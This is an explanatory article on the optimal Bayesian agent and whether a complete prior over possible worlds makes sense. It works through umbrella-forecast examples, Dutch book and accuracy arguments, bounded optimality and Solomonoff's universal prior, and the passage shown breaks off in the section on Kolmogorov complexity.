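# The optimal Bayesian agent and the complete prior over possible worlds

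## What is an optimal Bayesian agent?

An optimal Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner and decision-maker. It begins with a probability for every way the world could be, discards the ways that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English clergyman who proved a theorem about how evidence bears on probabilities. Nobody has built such an agent, because the calculations are too large for any physical computer. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists use it as a standard, and often call a real reasoner a better Bayesian the closer its beliefs and choices are to the agent's.

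An optimal Bayesian agent can hold a probability for every way the world could be only if there is a collection of all those ways and a single assignment of probabilities that covers it. *Introspective Bayes*, a 2024 forum essay, concludes that no complete collection exists and that the agent is therefore "conceptually contradictory". Whether the contradiction follows depends on exactly what the definition requires the agent to have.

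### The definition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts his description of an optimal Bayesian agent with *possible worlds*. A possible world is a maximally specific way things could turn out, so it settles every question the agent could ask, from tomorrow's weather to the position of each grain of sand on a beach. Exactly one possible world is actual, and the agent does not know which. The agent's *prior* is a function that gives each world a probability, and these probabilities add up to one.

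Bostrom wants the prior to favor simple worlds. He suggests Kolmogorov complexity as one way to measure a world's simplicity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that would print a full description of that world. Worlds with shorter programs get more probability. The agent's designers can also write background knowledge into the prior. Neither is required for the agent to learn and choose, and it would use the same calculations with a very different prior.

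The agent learns by *conditionalization*. Suppose that it observes E. Every world in which E is false drops to probability zero, and the agent rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. For a world w in which E is true,

P(w | E) = P(w) / P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of the prior probabilities of all the worlds in which E is true. (If P(E) is zero, because the agent had given no probability to what it now sees, the formula has no answer.) The new probabilities form the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation. Since the agent divides all the survivors by the same number, the proportions among them never change. A world that starts out three times as probable as another stays three times as probable until some observation eliminates one of the two.

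Bostrom pictures the agent's probability as an even layer of sand on a large sheet of paper. The sheet is divided into areas, one for each possible world, with larger areas for simpler worlds. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent takes the sand from their areas and spreads it evenly over the remaining ones, so the total amount never changes. To find the probability of rain tomorrow, the agent measures the sand on all the areas for worlds where it rains tomorrow.

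So far the definition describes a learner that does nothing. Bostrom adds a *utility function*, which gives each world a number for how desirable it is by the agent's basic preferences. The agent then goes through its available actions. For each action a, it works out what its probabilities would be if it had just observed itself taking a, and computes

EU(a) = Σ U(w) P(w | a),

with the sum running over all possible worlds. It takes the action with the highest total, and picks at random if there is a tie. An action or plan with the highest expected utility, as calculated with a given prior, is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior. Bostrom calls the learning rule and the decision rule together an "optimality notion", and remarks that researchers in artificial intelligence, epistemology, philosophy of science, economics and statistics have all made use of essentially the same one.

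### An umbrella and a forecast

For example, an agent following these rules might have to decide whether to carry an umbrella. It considers two questions, whether it will rain and whether the forecaster will announce a wet day or a dry one, so there are four possible combinations of answers. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, because an umbrella is a nuisance on a dry day. Going without one has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't.

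| World | Prior | After a wet forecast | After a dry forecast | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet forecast | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Rain, dry forecast | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 8 | 0 |
| No rain, wet forecast | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| No rain, dry forecast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 10 |

In the first case, the agent has to leave the house before the forecast, and its probability of rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8, and going without it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.0. The agent should therefore carry the umbrella, for a maximum expected utility of 6.8. With these utilities, the umbrella is the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds one third.

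If the agent then hears a wet forecast, it sets the two dry-forecast rows to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.4. The probability of rain rises to 0.75, and taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.5, compared with 2.5 for going without. If the forecast is dry, the agent sets the two wet-forecast rows to zero and divides the other two by 0.6. The probability of rain falls to one sixth, and going without has an expected utility of about 8.3, compared with 6.3 for taking the umbrella.

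A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and the agent can calculate a policy's value before it hears the forecast. It expects a wet forecast with probability 0.4 and a dry one with probability 0.6, so the policy of following the forecast is worth 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 8.33 = 8.0. The only other policies are always carrying the umbrella, worth 6.8, never carrying it, worth 6.0, and carrying it only after a dry forecast, worth 4.8. Following the forecast is therefore Bayes-optimal, and access to the forecast is worth 8.0 − 6.8 = 1.2 to this agent. If the forecaster never erred, following the forecast would be worth 9.2 and access to it 2.4.

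Bostrom's possible worlds include the agent's own action, so each row of the table strictly stands for two worlds, one with the umbrella and one without. The weather doesn't depend on whether the agent carries an umbrella, so the probability of each row is the same whichever action the agent considers. When the probability of an outcome does depend on the action, as passing an exam depends on studying, the formula needs P(w | a) instead of P(w).

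### What "optimal" promises

The figure of 8.0 is an average that the agent computes with its own probabilities, and its actual score can differ. With probability 0.1, rain follows a dry forecast. The agent that relied on the forecast then has no umbrella and scores 0, while a neighbour who always carries one never scores below 6. The agent was unlucky, but it made no mistake by its own standard.

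A bad prior can keep lowering an agent's average utility over many days, whereas bad luck tends to even out. A second agent with the same utilities might be convinced that the forecaster gets things backwards, and assign 0.3 to rain with a dry forecast, 0.1 to rain with a wet one, 0.1 to no rain with a dry one and 0.5 to no rain with a wet one. Its Bayes-optimal policy is to carry the umbrella exactly when the forecast is dry, which it expects to yield an average utility of 8.0. If the first agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies, the second agent will average 4.8, even though it conditionalizes and maximises expected utility correctly.

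"Optimal" thus means optimal according to the prior. In *Rationality of Belief*, the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) see this as a defect in their discipline's idea of rational belief, which requires only that a person have a prior over a "Grand State Space" of everything uncertain. They argue that this idea is too weak because it does not distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones. Giving simpler worlds higher prior probability, as Bostrom does, is one attempt to supply a further criterion, but it needs its own defence because the two rules are equally compatible with the second agent's prior.

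### What "complete" asks for

The agent is supposed to have a *complete prior*, which is a prior over every possible world. This involves three separate requirements, and an agent can meet one but fail another.

Each world must settle everything, but the four rows of the table leave open who won yesterday's election and whether the forecaster is sincere, so each row is really a large set of worlds. As the statistician Leonard J. Savage points out in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), "the brown egg is rotten" is a full description if only the brown egg matters, but it corresponds to 2,048 different states of a carton of a dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. Someone who thinks only about the brown egg ignores the differences between those states without denying them, which often does no harm. For a single morning's decision, the four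 rows cover every combination of weather and forecast that could occur.

The list must also be exhaustive. Savage contrasts neglecting a distinction with ignoring some states outright, and the second can leave the agent much worse off. Suppose the agent faces the umbrella decision every morning for a year. Each world must now specify the weather and the forecast for every day, and what sort of person the forecaster is. The agent lists only worlds with a sincere forecaster, and treats each day as an independent draw with the probabilities in the table. In fact the forecaster is as well informed as the agent supposes but reports the opposite of what he believes. The agent follows his forecasts and expects 8.0 a day but averages 4.8, which is less than the 6.8 it would get by ignoring him.

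Experience will not correct this. If sunny days keep following forecasts of rain, a sincere forecaster could have made each error honestly, and the agent's list includes worlds with any run of such errors, however long. But it includes no world in which the forecaster is insincere. Conditionalization only moves probability between worlds on the list, so after a hundred wrong forecasts the agent's probabilities for tomorrow are the same as they were on the first morning.

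The remaining requirement is that the prior give the actual world some weight. An agent might include the insincere forecaster among its hypotheses but give him probability zero. He then stays at zero, because rescaling zero yields zero, and the agent behaves exactly like one that never considered him. Suppose the prior instead gives him 1 per cent. A sunny day after a wet forecast has probability 0.5 if he is insincere and 0.1 if he is sincere, so each such day multiplies the odds on insincerity by five. Three in a row raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 125 to 99, a probability of about 0.56, and the agent now does best to carry the umbrella whatever the forecast. After a fourth, the probability is about 0.86, and the Bayes-optimal policy is to treat a wet forecast as a sunny one and a sunny forecast as a wet one.

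"Some weight" is harder to define when there are infinitely many worlds. One of Savage's examples is the infinite sequence of heads and tails from a coin that never wears out. An agent that believes the coin is fair gives probability zero to every particular sequence, including the one that occurs, but it has not overlooked that sequence the way the umbrella-carrier overlooked the insincere forecaster. So we can't always require an agent to give positive probability to the actual world on its own.

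### Where the idea comes from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, some of the core ideas go back to Bayes's 1763 paper. The idea of an agent that acts on its probabilities dates from the twentieth century. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of how economists came to adopt this idea, begins with the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1939 recast statistical problems as decisions under uncertainty. Wald's theory centered on "decision functions", rules that assign an action to each possible result of an experiment. The policies in the umbrella example are decision functions in this sense. Wald found priors useful for proving theorems but rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy of probability.

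Savage took probabilities to be a person's own degrees of belief. He described a decision by three things: the states the world might be in, the acts open to the person, and the consequence of each act in each state. By "the world" he meant the object the person is concerned about, which may be a single egg, and by a "state" he meant a description of it "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". His states are precursors of Bostrom's possible worlds, but a state has to specify only what is relevant.

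Savage considered a world large enough for every purpose, the entire past, present and future history of the universe, but drew back because he thought the notion vague and doubted that anyone could remove the vagueness without losing the universality. Later users of his theory have been less cautious, although Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, as Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Savage wanted to reform statistics and, according to Giocoli, admitted that he had failed. Economists took up the theory all the same. Giocoli reports their conception of a rational person in three tenets: represent uncertainty by probabilities, take in information by conditioning on it, and maximise expected utility. Gilboa and his co-authors add the principle that a state should resolve all uncertainty, which expands Savage's states into something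 close to complete possible worlds.

The preference for simplicity comes from a different line of work. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a general method of inductive inference that used Bayes's rule with a *universal prior*, which weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest program. Solomonoff was concerned with prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that an agent can be obtained by combining his account of learning with decision theory's account of choice. They suggest that optimal intelligence may amount to nothing more than this combination. Bostrom's box combines the two lines of work in the same way, so it also raises the questions of whether Savage's states can be expanded to include everything and whether Solomonoff's prior covers all possible worlds.

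### Too many worlds to compute

The umbrella example was easy because it had only four rows. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of rows, so twenty questions produce more than a million. Bostrom illustrates the problem with a deliberately simple set of worlds, each containing nothing but a computer monitor in an endless vacuum. The screen has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and each pixel is permanently on or permanently off. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 such worlds, a number about 301,000 digits long. Bostrom says this is more than the number of computations that anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe. No machine could list these worlds, let alone compute an expected utility over them, and they are a tiny fraction of the possibilities that a complete prior must cover.

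The agent also needs logical powers that no one has. Savage noted that a perfectly logical person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can decide. The ideal agent therefore knows the billionth digit of pi, although a human might reasonably bet on it.

A real reasoner can at most approximate the ideal. Bostrom describes artificial intelligence as a search for shortcuts that give up some of the ideal agent's optimality or generality so that a computer can finish the calculations. He still finds the ideal useful, both as a standard for judging the shortcuts and because we can sometimes work out what the agent would do in a special case.

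A huge number of worlds does not by itself prevent us from using the agent as a standard. The monitor worlds form a finite collection, and we can easily specify a prior by giving each one probability 1/2^1,000,000. Observing the top row of pixels then eliminates a definite set of worlds, and every expected utility has a definite value, although nobody will ever calculate most of them. These are well defined because the screen has a fixed number of pixels and the description of each world includes nothing else. A collection of every possible world has no such limit, and faster computers would not solve that problem.

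## Why is being closer to this agent counted as being better?

Bostrom uses the optimal Bayesian agent as a standard for judging the shortcuts that real reasoners have to take. This assumes that the agent's way of believing and choosing is ideal, and that reasoners who fall short of it do better the closer they come. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because getting closer to an ideal without reaching it can be worse than staying further away. For example, a swimmer who can get only nine tenths of the way across a river is safer staying on the bank.

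### Sure loss

A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability, one of which is that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition A and 0.6 in not-A. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. She has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses $0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a *Dutch book*.

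If someone's credences break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets that she should regard as fair but that together lose money in every possible case. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved it as a theorem. Credences that follow the rules never allow such a set of bets.

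Clara could refuse to bet. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss is only a symptom of her mistake, which is to value a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1.20 when it comes as two tickets. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, develops this reply by treating a Dutch book as a test of consistency. On her account, an agent is incoherent if it would accept a set of bets as fair even though the set loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. Her test supports the probability axioms, but she leaves open whether there is a good Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

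In the usual argument for conditionalization, the bookmaker trades with the agent both before and after the forecast. In the umbrella example, the agent's prior gives a wet forecast a probability of 0.4, and gives rain a probability of 0.75 if the forecast is wet. Suppose the agent plans to raise its credence in rain only to 0.6 after a wet forecast. Before the forecast, the bookmaker sells it two tickets at prices that are fair by its prior. The first costs 0.75 and pays 1 if it rains, with a refund if the forecast is dry. The second costs 0.06 and pays 0.15 if the forecast is wet. If the forecast is wet, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket at the agent's new price of 0.60. The agent loses 0.15 on the first ticket and gains 0.09 on the second, for a net loss of 0.06. If the forecast is dry, it gets its 0.75 back but loses the 0.06 it paid for the second ticket. If the agent planned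 to raise its credence above 0.75, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

"For certain" here means "in every world on the list". A football fan might think only of a home win and an away win, and give each a credence of 0.5. She will then pay 1 for a pair of tickets, one on each team, expecting to break even whichever team wins. If the match is a draw, she loses the 1 she paid. But she doesn't lose for certain, and her credences are coherent, since they are the same as those of someone who has considered a draw and given it probability zero. The Dutch book argument can therefore show that credences are incoherent, but not that they leave out a possibility.

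### Preferences and policies

Savage's representation theorem concerns a person's preferences among acts. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution over the states of the world, and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit), under which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't imply that she calculates anything, or that she ought to satisfy the axioms.

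The most disputed axiom is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires that if two acts have the same consequence in some state, her preference between them does not depend on what that consequence is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, discusses a famous apparent counterexample from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 100 red balls and 200 others, which are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win £1,000 on red than on green, but would rather win it on green-or-blue than on red-or-blue. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that blue also wins, so these preferences violate the principle. No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than green and the second requires the reverse. The textbook suggests that these people may simply like known chances, perhaps because they are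 easier to think about. Someone who finds the preferences reasonable as they stand has to give up the axiom and the theorem that relies on it.

Savage's theorem also requires a fixed set of states and a preference between any two acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to those states. If the football fan has not thought of a draw, none of her acts assigns it a consequence of its own. She can still satisfy every axiom, and the theorem then gives her a prior over only the other two results.

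Wald's complete class theorem requires neither preferences of this kind nor degrees of belief. It compares policies by their average performance in each state. For example, the original umbrella probabilities imply a forecaster who predicts rain on three quarters of rainy days and one sixth of dry days.

| Policy | Average utility on rainy days | Average utility on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 6.0 | 9.3 |
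| Always carry the umbrella | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 10.0 |
| Carry it only after a dry forecast | 2.0 | 6.7 |

Carrying the umbrella only after a dry forecast does worse than following the forecast in both kinds of weather, so nobody has a reason to do it. Wald proved that, when the list of states is finite and policies can be chosen at random, a policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior if no other policy does better in every state. With infinitely many states, one generally has to include limits of Bayes-optimal policies too. A statistician who doesn't believe in priors therefore has little to gain by avoiding Bayes-optimal policies. However, the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and whether a policy is beaten in every state depends on which states are listed. If we add the forecaster who reports the opposite of what he believes, carrying the umbrella only after a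 dry forecast scores 6.0 and 9.3 when he is at work, and no other policy does better in every state on the longer list.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a related result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). An agent that will conditionalize and maximise expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it acts. This is because, after looking, it can choose a different act for each observation or do whatever it would have done anyway, so its best policy must be worth at least as much as acting without looking. The umbrella-carrier's gain from 6.8 to 8.0 is an example. Good's theorem requires a list of the possible observations. It also concerns only what the agent expects, and an agent that wrongly trusts a forecaster also expects to gain by listening to him.

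### Accuracy

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce argued for coherence without mentioning bets or actions. He started from the idea that credences should be close to the truth. One measure of their distance from it is the *Brier penalty*. To calculate it, we count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then add up the squared gaps between these numbers and the person's credences. Clara's penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. With credences of 0.5 in both A and not-A, her penalty would be 0.50 either way, so she can know without any evidence about A that she could be more accurate.

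Joyce and later authors generalised this. For any incoherent credences in a finite set of propositions, some coherent credences have a lower penalty in every possible world, and no rival improves on coherent credences in this way. The result holds for a whole family of penalties that are *strictly proper*, meaning that a person with a coherent set of credences expects that set to have a lower penalty than any other. For the Brier penalty on a single proposition, someone with credence p expects credence x to cost

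p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when x = p.

The argument depends on the choice of penalty. If we add up the plain gaps instead of their squares, Clara's penalty is 1.0 whether her credences are 0.6 and 0.6 or 0.5 and 0.5, so she gains nothing by becoming coherent. Defenders of the argument reject the plain gap because it isn't proper. Under it, a person with a credence of 0.6 would expect the smallest penalty if she moved to 1.

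In *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the approach to learning. They proved that, of all plans for changing credences after each possible observation, conditionalization has the lowest expected penalty. In the umbrella example, the agent that conditionalizes expects a Brier penalty of 0.317 for its credences in rain and no rain. If it plans to stop at a credence of 0.6 in rain after a wet forecast, it expects 0.335. The agent calculates both figures with its own prior. In the accuracy theorems, "every possible world" again means every world that the agent's propositions can describe. All these arguments compare ways of spreading credence over a given list of worlds, so they can't establish whether the list is right.

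### Degrees of incoherence

People fail the coherence test constantly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. A coherent agent would collect the money, because the factors, 181 and 457, follow from arithmetic it already accepts. If nobody can be coherent, learning that someone is incoherent isn't much use, and we would like to know whether some people are less incoherent than others.

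Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argued that an unattainable ideal can still matter if we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. Molinari (2024, *Synthese*) recounts Zynda's comparison with a machinist who has to make a cylinder. No lathe produces a perfect one, but a rounder part fits the machine better, so the specification is still a good guide. Zynda ordered people's beliefs by which parts of them were coherent, an ordering that ignores how far wrong the degrees of belief are.

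Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, does take account of it. She represents a person's credences as a point in space and measures the distance to the nearest coherent point. Clara is at (0.6, 0.6), and the coherent points form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the nearest one to her is (0.5, 0.5). Staffel shows that the more incoherent a person is, the more she stands to lose from a Dutch book, if we standardise the size of the bets. Otherwise the bookmaker could make anyone's loss as large as he liked. But there are many ways to measure distance from coherence, and they can rank the same people differently.

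Some possible moves for Clara show why the direction matters as well as the distance:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Certain loss | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Each step Clara takes toward (0.5, 0.5) makes her more accurate whether A is true or false, so she benefits even if she never gets there. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) proves that, for suitable pairs of measures, incoherent credences always have such a route. Moving to (0.9, 0.1) also eliminates the certain loss, but it triples her penalty if A is false. The only coherent credences that improve on Clara's in both cases assign A a value between about 0.49 and 0.51.

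The machinist can compare any two parts by their roundness, but De Bona and Staffel have shown only that each incoherent person has a good direction in which to change her credences. Someone at (0.75, 0.35) is nearer to coherence than Clara, but is much less accurate if A is false. Molinari proves that a person's degree of incoherence, on De Bona and Staffel's measures, equals the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy that she could have had. For Clara, this is 0.02, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), and for the other person it is 0.005. The other person is therefore passing up less, and Molinari finds it natural to think less badly of someone who passes up a sure gain of 1 than of someone who passes up a sure gain of 90. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that this makes her credences better. Babic objects that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people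 depend too much on luck.

Evidence can also make the nearest coherent point the wrong one to aim for. If Clara knows that A has an objective chance of 0.9, she should expect a penalty of 0.50 at (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.18 at (0.9, 0.1), although her penalty at the second point would be 1.62 if A were false. Konek uses a similar case in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* to argue that being harder to exploit is not the same as choosing well. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. He can choose between two gambles. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he uses his credence in heads, he takes the second gamble, which has an expected payoff of 4.6 by the known chances. If he moves to the nearest coherent point, 0.5 and 0.5, nobody can make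 a Dutch book against him, but he takes the first gamble, which has an expected payoff of 3.8.

*Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of Staffel's book, describes a "bundle" strategy she considers for including evidence. It measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all the requirements of rationality together. If Clara's credences must be coherent and match the known chance, only (0.9, 0.1) is acceptable. Her squared distance from that point is 0.34 where she starts, 0.32 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.085 at (0.75, 0.35), so the move to (0.75, 0.35), which looked reckless without evidence, is now the better one. In this example, being closer is good only once we have decided which credences to measure the distance to.

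### When one condition cannot be met

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason for caution in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for reaching its best state, it is in general no longer best to meet the others. For example, a monopolist that pollutes a river produces too little, but breaking up the monopoly to improve competition may raise output enough to ruin the river.

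The umbrella-carrier whose list leaves out the insincere forecaster is in the same position. It averages 4.8 when it follows the ideal agent's other rules, and 6.8 when it breaks a second rule by ignoring the forecasts. The ideal agent, with a complete list, would eventually work out what the forecaster was doing and approach 8.0. So the umbrella-carrier gets closer to the ideal agent's performance by breaking two rules than by breaking one.

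Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, finds the same pattern in pure reasoning, where people with imperfect credences don't always do best by forming new ones as an ideal agent would. Sometimes they can't do so at all, because conditionalization is not defined for incoherent starting credences, as De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, where they design a replacement rule. People also need to allow for their own weaknesses. If a reliable friend tells someone that 23 times 17 is not 391, she should usually check her working. An ideal agent would be right to ignore him, since the product is 391, but a person who was that confident in all her answers would fail to correct the wrong ones.

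Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, argues that in such cases a person may have no ideal counterpart to be compared with. To measure how far someone is from her ideal counterpart, we have to imagine an ideal agent with the same evidence. Suppose that a woman takes part in a psychology experiment and judges a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. She then reads about this error, learns that she is bad at probability, and sensibly starts asking others for help. An ideal agent can't know that it is bad at probability, because it isn't. So no ideal agent has her evidence, and we have no ideal credences to compare with hers. Daoust concedes that the problem doesn't affect requirements such as coherence, which don't depend on evidence, but it does affect many others, including conditionalization.

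### Ngo's objection

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo (2020) doubts that the ideal agent has much to do with reasoning. He compares it to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that contains only an enormous lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the optimal action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would behave like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works. Ngo believes an ideal Bayesian is similar. It simulates every possible universe and crosses out the ones that don't fit its observations, which is a different activity from thinking, and we shouldn't expect to learn much about one from the other just because they give the same answers in the infinite limit.

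Ngo adds a dialogue in which the literal-minded Alice tries to become more Bayesian. She offers to consider every sceptical hypothesis, to describe the whole universe in each of them, to calculate her credences to more decimal places, and to stop testing her theories by prediction, since an ideal agent could just as well update after seeing the evidence. Bob, the Bayesian, rejects each proposal as silly for a human being. His remaining advice is mostly to think in probabilities, start from base rates and change one's mind when the evidence changes. Ngo thinks this is good advice that would be better justified if each piece had to be defended separately.

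The most direct reply in the discussion under Ngo's essay compares the ideal agent to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. A good engine designer knows the equations of thermodynamics, even though writing them on the engine wouldn't improve a car. Another commenter points out that science often uses infinite limits. Thermodynamics treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and computer scientists compare algorithms by their running times on very large inputs. Ngo replies that he knows no general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones. He thinks that where nobody has yet shown that an abstraction models intelligence well, people easily overrate their best mathematics, because only proofs look like concrete progress. A compromise suggested in the same discussion is to check in each new field that the limit works in practice, since the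 matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical. Another comment defends the ideal as a useful fiction that the commenter needs to state ideas such as costly signalling precisely.

Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes two kinds of idealisation. Some only simplify quantities, and we can reverse them by putting the quantities back. Others remove an essential part of the structure, which no correction can restore. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that a creature can have beliefs and desires even if its ability to deduce their consequences is far from perfect. Hooker thinks that, on the most plausible reading of Cherniak, traditional theories of rationality are idealisations of the second kind.

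The Carnot engine belongs to the first kind. Between 600 and 300 kelvin it turns half its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine converts 30 per cent knows it falls 20 points short and can look for the losses. Clara's 0.02 is also a shortfall that can be calculated, and the reply to Ngo succeeds for small problems like hers. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a scientist's beliefs about the whole universe, so the analogy with the Carnot engine is mostly a hope in that case.

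### The best program for a given machine

A real agent takes time to calculate expected utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down and work out which turn is better. If calculating has any drawback, such as the time it takes, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than sitting down. The textbook concludes that habits and rules of thumb can be efficient ways to maximise expected utility.

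In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard, which accounts for the time computation takes. They evaluate the whole program that runs on a machine, whereas the ideal agent's standard applies to each action separately. Let V(p, M, E) be the expected utility of running program p on machine M in a class of environments E. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher V. Suppose that a slow machine takes so long to interpret the forecast that the delay reduces expected utility by 2. Following the forecast is then worth 8.0 − 2 = 6.0, so the bounded-optimal program always carries the umbrella, which is worth 6.8. On a faster machine, where the delay reduces expected utility by only 0.5, the program that follows the forecast is better, with an expected utility of 7.5.

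A machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be best, and the standard can always be met. But finding that program may be harder than any problem it will solve. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it matches the best program on sufficiently hard problems.

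Bounded optimality avoids the complaint that nobody could live up to the ideal, but it still requires a list of possible worlds. To calculate V, the designer has to decide which environments E contains and how probable each one is. If the designer leaves out the insincere forecaster, the bounded-optimal program on a fast machine will rely on his forecasts.

### What "closer" could mean without the agent

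If *Introspective Bayes* is right that no agent can have a complete prior, "closer to the ideal" might still mean further along a sequence that never ends, though it can't mean closer to an agent with such a prior. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, but a person who knew only fractions could still see that 1.41 is a better attempt than 1.4, because its square is 1.9881 rather than 1.96. Agents with longer and longer lists of worlds could improve in a similar way without ever reaching a final agent, provided that something measures their progress as the square does for fractions.

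The limit of a sequence may be a poor guide to any particular stage. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, a forum post, considers a computer that revises its credences over time so that they converge on an uncomputable prior. At every moment some Dutch book would work against the computer, but each one eventually stops working. The post questions whether this justifies anything about the credences at a finite time. The doubt is reasonable, because the credences could be terrible for a billion years and still converge. Computable approximations of AIXI, an uncomputable agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior, raise the same question.

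An engineer could measure how close a program comes to the best program that the machine can run. On the fast machine, a program that always carries the umbrella falls short of the best one by 7.5 − 6.8 = 0.7. Calculating this difference requires a machine and a set of environments with probabilities, but not an agent that has considered every possible world.

The least demanding option is a local norm, which applies only to the propositions that a person has actually considered. Clara improves by 0.02 when she moves to (0.5, 0.5), because A is either true or false in every world, including those that nobody has thought of. *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents* (Fuchs and Hartmann 2024) gives a local result for people who have thought of only some of the possible theories. They can rank those theories in the same order as an ideal agent would, if they know enough about what the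 theories predict. Suppose that a scientist gives two theories probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while an ideal agent gives them 0.3 and 0.2 and keeps the other half for theories that the scientist hasn't imagined. They agree about which of the two is more probable and by what ratio. But if the scientist pays 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1 when the leading theory is true, she pays twice what the ideal agent thinks the ticket is worth.

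## How can a prior cover every computable world?

The scientist in the last example overpaid because her list left out theories she hadn't imagined. Solomonoff's universal prior includes such theories without anyone having to imagine them. If a theory is precise enough for a computer to work out its predictions, some program computes them. A simple procedure can write out every possible program, one after another, and the universal prior gives each one a probability above zero.

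The agent receives its observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s, which is how computers store text, pictures and weather records. A *hypothesis* is a probability distribution over these sequences. A deterministic world is the special case that assigns probability 1 to a single sequence. Two worlds that would always produce the same observations count as one hypothesis, because the agent could never tell them apart by observation.

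### Programs as hypotheses

The construction needs a *universal machine*, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a description of it. On such a machine U, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, Bostrom's measure of simplicity, is the length in bits of its shortest program:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than a list of the results will reproduce them.

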